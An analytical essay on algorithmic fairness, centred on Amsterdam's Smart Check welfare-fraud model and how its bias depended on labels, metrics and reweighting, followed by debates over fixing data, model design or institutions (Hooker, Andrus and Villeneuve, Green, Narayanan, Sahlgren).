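The survey found that disclosure had declined. After early criticism of web data, several teams released their filters and documented the results. Later reports tended to follow the datasheet format but give only generic descriptions. The survey covered pretraining filters, and a developer could publish all of its filters without revealing who rated its model's answers or what instructions the raters received.

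Some more recent disclosures are specific about sources. *EngGPT2* (2026) names FineWeb-2 among its training data and lists the five languages taken from it. It also states that FineWeb-2 draws on 96 Common Crawl copies from 2013 to April 2024 and may still contain people's names and phone numbers. Because FineWeb-2 is public, anyone can combine this information with Al Ghussin and colleagues' labels to estimate which countries the web text came from. Nobody outside the company can make this estimate for a model whose developer reports only that it used "web data".

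## 2021 to 2025: Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam disclosed far more about its model, which was much smaller. The city designed Smart Check ("Slimme Check" in Dutch) to flag welfare applications for closer review. It followed much of the technical advice on fairness, tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and stopped the project that November. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few outsiders have evaluated public systems in use.

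Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the city's code and documents in January 2023 and received them at once. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The newsroom says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was a first.

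### The aim, the model and the training data

Officials had reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of these parents were migrants or migrants' children. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors. This history appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article that Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

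In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

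The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each feature raises or lowers a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

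The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", although they flagged only about 7% of applicants overall. The training data therefore came mostly from people whom a caseworker had already suspected, a problem known as selective labels. This left the model with few examples of ordinary applications to learn from.

The label was also a problem because it recorded somebody's judgement that a case deserved investigation, while the city wanted to find wrong or unlawful applications. The city acknowledged that this judgement was open to subjective interpretation.

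### The welfare recipients' council objects

In late 2021 the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council asked the city to stop the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the council also objected that some variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

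The developers removed age and several other variables but continued the project, which the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. Removing variables addressed only one of the objections. Even an unbiased model would have scored every applicant to find a small minority, and elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

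### How the metric changes the verdict

The city's analysts ran the first model in May 2022. Lighthouse published these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
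| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake.

The verdict changes with the measure because the groups had different base rates. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants labelled as not worth investigating. Those labelled as not worth investigating were therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, of non-Dutch applicants, and the other 60% were labelled as worth investigating. The same calculation shows that 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. Both shares are close to the share in the training data and far above 7%, so these figures probably describe the kind of case that caseworkers had already singled out.

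Every measure except the first also depends on the labels. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, and 354 of those flags were correct according to the labels. If 33 of those 354 labels were wrong, fewer than one in ten, and every Dutch label was right, the share of mistaken flags would be the same in both groups and the apparent bias against Dutch applicants would disappear. The gap in the second row would grow from 4 percentage points to more than 7.

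Amsterdam chose the second row as its definition of fairness. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought the last row measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. That reasoning is sensible, but the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published the same month as the first test, includes a decision tree for choosing a metric. The tree leads to Amsterdam's metric only if a team answers yes to "Do you trust the labels?"

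### Reweighting and its side effects

The city tested the model on newer applications, from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

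The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, much as Kamiran and Calders had proposed. Among applicants labelled "investigation-worthy", non-Western applicants counted for less and Western ones for more, and the weighting was reversed among those labelled as not worth investigating. The weights would have been the same whether the groups' labels differed because caseworkers were prejudiced or because the applications themselves differed.

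In testing, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning said.

Other gaps grew. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken widened substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city did not notice this because it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

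Lighthouse calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because the impossibility proofs do not show that narrowing one gap always widens another.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that equal results for migrants as a whole do not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in one part of the city. A developer can keep dividing the groups, but smaller groups are harder to test.

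### The live pilot

Over several months in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. According to Lighthouse, the model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

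Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account but includes no figures. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is better documented, but the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain in both. Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article says a human also reviewed each application.

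In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning said more cautiously that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted to test it for about another year. De Zwart had advised the city earlier that month to give up, because it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council backed the decision to stop in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

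No method is widely accepted for deciding how large a gap counts as discrimination, so the City of Amsterdam's handbook tells each team to set a limit with the people involved. Lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure how far measurements of such gaps overlap with the legal test for discrimination, according to the Dutch report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026).

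### Why the bias might have reversed

The pilot produced two surprises, too many flags and a reversed bias, and they may have different causes.

The training data and the threshold can largely explain the excess of flags. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, compared with 7% of real applicants, and the two kinds of case otherwise looked the same in both settings. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower base rate gives

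0.56 / 0.44 × 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.096

or a probability of about 9%. A person just above the threshold would then be ten times as likely to be fine as to be worth investigating. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true figure could differ. Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low, partly because false positives far outnumbered false negatives in the pilot. That evidence is weaker than it looks if staff gave unflagged applications only an ordinary review, since they would have missed some of the problems that a full investigation would find.

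Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. It is unclear whether it would also have removed the bias, because a gap between groups can be larger at one threshold than at another. Testing this requires the applicants' scores, but the city released only totals at a single threshold.

The published data show that reweighting narrowed the gap it was meant to narrow, because Lighthouse could compare results before and after it. Reweighting alone cannot explain why the same model performed so differently in the pilot. Either the applicants had changed, staff were judging them differently, or the difference was due to chance.

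With 1,600 applications, chance could plausibly explain the gap between women and men. Suppose half the applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher would mean 49 women, or nine more people. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also a 22% difference, a gap that large would appear only about 4% of the time. Lighthouse has published the totals for each group, so anyone can run this test on the real numbers. However, comparing eight groupings makes it more likely that at least one sizeable gap will arise by chance.

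A change in the applicants is harder to check. The earlier test used applications submitted at least a year before the pilot, and people applying in 2023 may have had different assets, housing or benefit histories. Comparing the 15 features across the two periods would show whether they did, but the released totals do not include those features.

Subjective labels could also have produced the reversal. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group deserve investigation. Staff judge every Dutch case correctly but also find fault with 10 non-Dutch applicants who did nothing wrong. The records show 50 wrongful flags for Dutch applicants and 40 for non-Dutch ones. The model appears biased against Dutch applicants, although the only bias is the staff's, against non-Dutch applicants. There is no evidence that this happened in Amsterdam, but totals based on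 the staff's own judgements cannot rule it out.

All of these explanations rest on figures that the city could not fully reproduce. When its staff reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their results for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse found the conclusions substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. Still, a small gap between groups is less reliable when the city cannot recreate the data behind it.

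### What a check of the data could have revealed

The City of Amsterdam's handbook warns of historical bias, selection bias and the abstraction traps, and gives "fraudulent behaviour" as an example of a construct that nobody can observe directly. It also recommends datasheets and using several measures of the target instead of one. But it was published after the developers had built the first model, and it states that most datasets have labels readers can trust.

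The city could have tested that advice inexpensively by giving a sample of old case files, with names and nationalities removed, to a second set of investigators. If they had overturned a tenth of the "investigation-worthy" labels for non-Dutch applicants and none for Dutch ones, the city would have known before reweighting anything that its error rates were unreliable.

The second check is to re-examine a random sample of all applications, including those no caseworker had found suspicious. The city had already shown that experts could re-examine files without consequences for applicants. If 7% of applications were worth investigating, the experts would have found about 28 in a random sample of 400. That would have been enough to show that the training data were badly unrepresentative and the threshold needed adjusting, but too few to compare groups reliably.

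Neither check would have predicted that the model would become biased against women and Dutch applicants. If the cause was a change in who applied, only new applications could reveal it. The city could have checked for this bias by running the reweighted model on applications as they arrived, without acting on the scores.

The handbook also includes the question behind the solutionism trap, whether a model is the right solution at all. The Participation Council had answered that question in 2022, and better labels would not have addressed its objection that the search was disproportionate. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

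### Rotterdam and the caseworkers

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, in use from 2018 to 2021, had much more obvious faults. The consulting firm Accenture built it from known fraud cases, using 315 variables, including some about motherhood, past partners and enrolment in language courses. The people it rated highest risk included young migrant mothers who had money problems and spoke poor Dutch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that the city had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

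In 2021 a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cited a report by Rotterdam's court of audit and asked whether variables such as low literacy could indirectly bring in ethnic background (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The government replied that Rotterdam did check its variables for discrimination but needed to keep better records of these checks.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the bias before using the model by studying its categories and the history of Dutch welfare policy. For decades, they write, policymakers had treated single migrant mothers as suspect, and the choice of variables continued that pattern. The argument is convincing for Rotterdam, where the list of variables gave the problem away. The same method would have found less in Amsterdam, which had removed the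 most obvious variables. There the doubts concerned who had been investigated and how staff had judged them, and neither is visible in a list of features.

Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam also measured bias in its manual process. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, as was the model in the pilot. This finding also relies on staff judgements, so prejudice among investigators could have distorted it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised to hear that the existing system was discriminatory, as the council had always said it was.

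When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision", since many of de Zwart's concerns applied to caseworkers as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Ending the pilot was still reasonable, because the model was meant to produce fewer, better-targeted investigations and had not done so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

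## 2020 to 2026: whether to fix the model, the data or the institution

Amsterdam's developers reweighted their training data, while the welfare recipients who advised the city wanted it to abandon the project. Researchers have argued more generally about whether to change the model, the data or the institution that uses them.

### A pixelated picture of Barack Obama

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that produces sharp faces from blurred ones, and got back the face of a white man. Many different faces look the same when reduced to a few pixels, so PULSE cannot recover the original. It uses StyleGAN, a model that generates faces, to search for a face that would match the pixelated picture if shrunk.

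Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs, which showed mainly white people. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote, adding that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had proposed datasheets and co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms could not be attributed to dataset bias alone. In a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, she had told computer vision researchers that "fairness is about society as well".

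LeCun then clarified his position in a series of posts collected by The Gradient. He wrote that social bias in machine learning can come from the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective and the way people use it. But he argued that modern networks learn their own features from raw images, which leaves data as the main source of bias. He preferred to correct it by showing the network each category of example equally often during training. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that focusing on data in this way takes responsibility away from the designer, who should examine the assumptions built into an algorithm.

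Two small tests suggest that both the data and the design mattered. The artist Mario Klingemann kept the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, this produced more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that PULSE's creators retrained their system on more diverse photographs, and that its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. Neither test addresses Gebru's wider concern about how people use such technology against marginalised groups.

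### What compression does to different groups

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against blaming data alone. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later critique of bias-centred ethics, summarises her two conditions for fixing harm through data: developers must know in advance which characteristics matter, and they must have complete and reliable labels for them. Developers rarely meet either condition, so Hooker wanted them to examine their design choices too.

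Her evidence includes experiments on compression, which makes a model small enough to run on a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then compared ordinary models with "pruned" ones, from which they had removed most of the numerical weights. Both kinds used the same photographs, so the data alone could not explain a difference between them.

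Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed unevenly. A false positive here is a person classified as blond who is not. The rates for the pruned models are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Error | Ordinary models | Pruned models | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, men | 0.9% | 1.4% | +50% |
| False positives, women | 4.1% | 4.4% | +6% |
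| False negatives, men | 62.7% | 67.9% | +8% |
| False negatives, women | 19.1% | 26.8% | +40% |

The experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows that compression can redistribute errors, but not that the rarer group is always harmed more. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. The researchers emphasised the false positives and concluded that compression sacrifices rare cases to preserve overall accuracy. However, false negatives rose more for women, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

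Later studies are mixed too. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from a speech-recognition model. Removing two of its 32 audio layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Further training reduced errors for everyone, but proportionally more for Asian speakers than for Black speakers. On a different set of recordings, in three languages, gaps between accents did not clearly widen. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much chance variation in training contributed to the results.

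A language model's average bias score can hide changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that one compression method raised a model's age bias by 9.4 points on a standard test and lowered its bias on combinations of race and gender by 1.2 points. The overall score hardly moved, but bias against individual groups changed with no clear pattern.

Even if compression hurts rare cases because the data made them rare, which would be LeCun's best reply, a developer can still choose between collecting more pictures of blond men and compressing the model less. Hooker argues that changing the design can be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. Her team also found that ordinary and compressed models disagree disproportionately on images with rare attributes, so an auditor can find some of the people at risk without demographic labels. But neither remedy corrects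 a bad label. A model trained on arrests as a stand-in for crimes will still predict arrests, even if a developer compresses it less or shows it each group equally often.

### The risks of collecting more data

Design choices can also trade accuracy for privacy. A summary of Hooker's article gives the example of differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It can reduce accuracy for groups with few records, whose members may be most at risk if their data are exposed.

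In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve, who both worked at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examine the dangers of collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer. They think researchers have paid too little attention to how this can harm the people it is supposed to help, though they do not oppose all such collection.

An organisation that collects sensitive data for one purpose can later use them for another or share them with others. In 2020 the US Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN, a tool built to predict reoffending and guide rehabilitation, to decide which prisoners could go home during the pandemic. Immigration authorities have bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Data about some members of a group can therefore expose others who shared nothing. Fear of such uses can also make people disclose less.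 Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr disclosed their HIV status after learning that the company had shared this information with analytics firms.

Misclassification can keep an audit from detecting discrimination. A common American method estimates race from surname and postcode, but it has only six categories, one of which combines Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Suppose a lender approves 80% of 900 applicants from one community in that category and 40% of 100 from another. The combined rate is 76%. If the lender also approves 76% of white applicants, it appears to satisfy demographic parity, even though applicants from the second community get loans half as often as those from the first.

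Race has several dimensions, so adding more categories would not solve every problem. A woman may identify as multiracial while most people who meet her see her as Black. If a landlord discriminates by appearance, an audit based on how she describes herself may miss it. Auditors therefore need to know how discrimination is likely to happen before they choose what to record.

The organisation that holds the data usually also decides what counts as fair. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the insurance industry's idea of "actuarial fairness", under which each person pays for their own statistical risk. Insurers used this idea to justify charging some demographic groups more, which people might otherwise have called discrimination.

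The strongest reply is that discrimination is harder to prove without data, and Andrus and Villeneuve themselves give an example. Early in the pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their Covid-19 records, which largely hid the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people. Obermeyer and colleagues also needed to know patients' race to find the fault in the hospital software.

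Andrus and Villeneuve therefore propose giving people control over the data about them. In a data cooperative, members pool their information and decide together how others may use it, while in a data trust an independent trustee manages it for them. Some Indigenous tribes already collect their own data and have rejected outside definitions of membership based on "blood quantum", or degree of ancestry. Encryption can protect individuals further by letting a company learn only group totals.

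Poor people may join a trust because it pays, which would widen existing inequalities in privacy, and companies have little reason to deal with a trust unless the law or public pressure makes them. The EU's new permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias is also hard to combine with trusts, because it leaves the data with the organisation being examined and restricts sharing.

### Green's substantive fairness

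In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green develops the argument he and Hu made in 2018 that an accurate score can still serve an unjust policy. He distinguishes formal fairness, which concerns one decision at a time, from substantive fairness, which also concerns the social hierarchies behind the decision and whether the decision makes them worse.

Suppose that, partly because of segregation and underfunded schools, 30 of every 100 Black defendants awaiting trial and 20 of every 100 white defendants would commit a new crime if released. A perfect risk score would flag exactly those people, so it would satisfy equalized odds and calibration. Judges who jailed everyone it flagged would still jail Black defendants 1.5 times as often as white defendants.

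Green's method has three steps. A researcher first asks whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision worsens it. If neither is true, ordinary fairness methods may be enough. Otherwise, the researcher looks for reforms that would reduce the inequality, and only then considers whether an algorithm could help with them.

Green describes two kinds of reform, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. A "relational" reform changes the social conditions that put one group at a disadvantage. For example, better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime and so narrow the gap in risk. A "structural" reform makes the decision matter less. If the county in the example jailed only a tenth of the people flagged, it would jail 3 of every 100 Black defendants and 2 of every 100 white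 defendants. The ratio would still be 1.5, but the gap would shrink from 10 people per hundred to 1.

Algorithms can help with such reforms. Several US states use them to clear old criminal records faster, which probably benefits minorities and poor people most. A risk score could also direct defendants to support services instead of jail.

Green calls this an escape from the "impossibility of fairness", but he does not dispute the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. He argues that the conflict between metrics is most troubling when an oppressed group is more likely to have a disadvantageous trait and a policy punishes people for having it. Changing either condition makes the conflict less important.

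Raicu's reply to earlier critics also applies here, because judges have to decide cases while reform is under way. Green answers that adopting a risk score makes pretrial detention look legitimate and hinders alternatives to it. If he is right, a fairer score could do harm in the long run. But his claim is causal, and testing it would require evidence from places that adopted such scores and places that did not.

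### Narayanan's "category error"

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan shares Green's interest in institutions but is more cautious about that claim. He wrote a textbook on fairness with Barocas and Hardt, and describes the work as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), a chapter for a 2026 book of debates on AI ethics, he argues that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. The possible category error is much the same as the "abstraction error" that Selbst and colleagues described in 2019.

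Hiring software is one of Narayanan's main examples. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, a tool called Retorio gave the applicant a much higher score. A bias audit can miss this kind of fault. A lottery that selects 30% of applicants would, on average, select 30% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified people in every group, so it would meet both demographic parity and equalized odds without predicting job performance.

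Narayanan gives three reasons why the focus on discrimination has so often failed:

- A gap between groups may be a symptom of a broken institution. Employers may buy dubious software because their interviews do not work well either.
- People may have no effective way to appeal, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.
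- The dispute may be political. In 2016 white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Researchers can measure the gap, but not determine how much of the country's past injustice one company must repair.

Narayanan also lists partial successes. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, though he points readers to an outside evaluation of the change. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women. British police changed a risk tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, over concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits the fairness movement with the public scrutiny and legal pressure behind such changes.

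The list shows that success is possible, but not how rare it is. Companies seldom make the news when they find a biased model before launch and drop it, so public cases probably undercount the harms that fairness work has prevented. They may also undercount harms that nobody has detected. Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. His argument that metrics often miss the main problem is therefore better supported than his estimate of how little the movement has achieved.

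### How to design an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan wants researchers to keep measuring. He proposes that they study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software together set goals, write rules and decide individual cases.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials often learn what they value only by choosing between particular policies. But machine learning needs a stated objective before training begins, and if officials cannot supply one, developers may pick whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan thinks this has happened in allocating donated organs, where algorithms have favoured goals such as saving the most years of life over other ideas of who deserves a transplant, with little public debate.

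Researchers can also compare a model with other uses of the same money. Suppose a welfare office has €1 million and support costs €1,000 per family. With a simple rule, it can help 1,000 families, 500 of them among the neediest. If a predictive model costs €250,000, the office can help only 750 families, and two-thirds of them must be among the neediest to match the simple rule. Narayanan cites Juan Carlos Perdomo's work showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving predictions.

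Decisions depend on staff as well as software. Kentucky's introduction of pretrial risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson found that judges within the same county responded similarly to defendants of both races, but that judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than those in racially mixed urban areas. This is a real-world example of the framing trap, and a fairness test of the scores alone would not have revealed the difference between counties.

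### Technical work in an unjust institution

Some of the same evidence supports the case for technical work. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges who followed a prediction model could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer defendants with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The Kentucky study suggests that real judges may not follow the model. Still, if courts will detain some people whatever researchers think of the practice, thousands of others would benefit greatly from a tool that keeps them out of jail.

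Computing can also help reformers make their case. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan quotes, says that computing can "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Narayanan adds that bias is easier to measure in one central system than across thousands of human decisions. This is partly why ProPublica's COMPAS investigation drew public attention to racial disparities in criminal justice. Green agrees that algorithms can support wider reform, so he disagrees with technical researchers mainly about whether the algorithm should come first.

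Philosophers have a related dispute about ideal theory. John Rawls used the term for the study of what justice would require if everyone followed its principles and circumstances were favourable. Non-ideal theory starts from a world with past injustice and people who break the rules. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that fairness metrics are small-scale ideals, because researchers treat a gap between groups as a distance from perfection and then try to close it. Researchers cannot tell from a metric alone what caused the gap or who should repair it.

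Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), accepts much of this criticism and describes six alternatives. They look like this for a bank that wants to lend fairly:

| Approach | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| Negativist | Remove clear injustices without first defining perfect fairness |
| Comparativist | Choose the best available option, including its present loan officers |
| Transitional | Improve in steps, checking that early gains do not cause later harm |
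| Attention to causes | Find out how past discrimination shaped applicants' records |
| Attention to use | Follow the score through to actual loans and their effects |
| Partial compliance | Plan for other lenders and its own staff to ignore the rules |

Under partial compliance, only some employers follow a fairness standard. Suppose ten employers each hire 100 people. Five of them hire 50 women each and the other five hire 30, so women get 40% of the jobs. To raise that share to 50%, the five fair employers would have to hire 70 women each. It is unclear whether they have a duty to make up for the others, and fairness metrics can't be used to settle the question.

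Sahlgren argues that ideal and non-ideal approaches complement each other. Metrics help define a goal, which a bank may lose sight of if it accepts one compromise after another. But a goal gives little guidance when every available model falls short of it. This is a good reason for researchers to keep both approaches, though Sahlgren makes a philosophical argument and does not test whether combining them leads to fairer loans. Comparing a model with the bank's current loan officers is probably the most useful first step, because it also exposes human bias that the bank may never have measured.

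### How far apart the two literatures remain

In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences, such as law and sociology. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in the distribution of results. Twenty-three of the 25 human-science papers treated fairness as a product of history, power and structural inequality.

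The proposed remedies differ just as much. Among the engineering reviews, 39 covered changes to the model and 33 covered changes to the data, but only 5 discussed legal regulation. Ten of the 25 human-science papers discussed legal frameworks, 11 recommended including affected people in design or oversight, and 7 argued for refusing to build some systems.

The two fields agree more about what is wrong than about how to fix it. The difficulty engineering reviews reported most often was that fairness depends on context, and several expressed doubt that statistical methods could address the root causes of discrimination. Engineers often acknowledge the sociotechnical critique but still recommend technical methods, perhaps because those are the ones they control.

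The counts probably exaggerate the divide, because Valença and de Souza Santos looked for human-science papers that examined social effects or criticised engineers' approaches. They also compared reviews, which summarise many studies, with individual papers.

### What evidence can settle

Most proposals involve both disagreements about facts, such as whether an intervention reduces harm, and disagreements about values or who has the authority to decide.

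| Proposal | What researchers could find out | What someone would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a model | How errors change for each group | Whether lower costs justify more errors for one group |
| Collect data on race | Whether they reveal hidden discrimination, and whether people avoid the service | Who holds the data and defines the groups |
| Adopt a pretrial risk score | Whether fewer people go to jail, and whether wider reform slows down | How much liberty to trade for safety |
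| Extend same-day delivery | What caused the racial gap and what closing it would cost | How much of that cost the company should bear |

Evidence can still inform a judgement about values. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and they concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. A court that rejected this way of weighing liberty against safety would need to defend another.

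Narayanan thinks disputes over values belong in democratic politics, and that fairness researchers should try to persuade the public instead of writing their own answers into software. This would make the choices more legitimate. But he also notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and a majority may be content with a system that harms a minority. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to limit what majorities can do. Andrus and Villeneuve would give the affected groups more control, which raises the problem of who speaks for a group whose members disagree.
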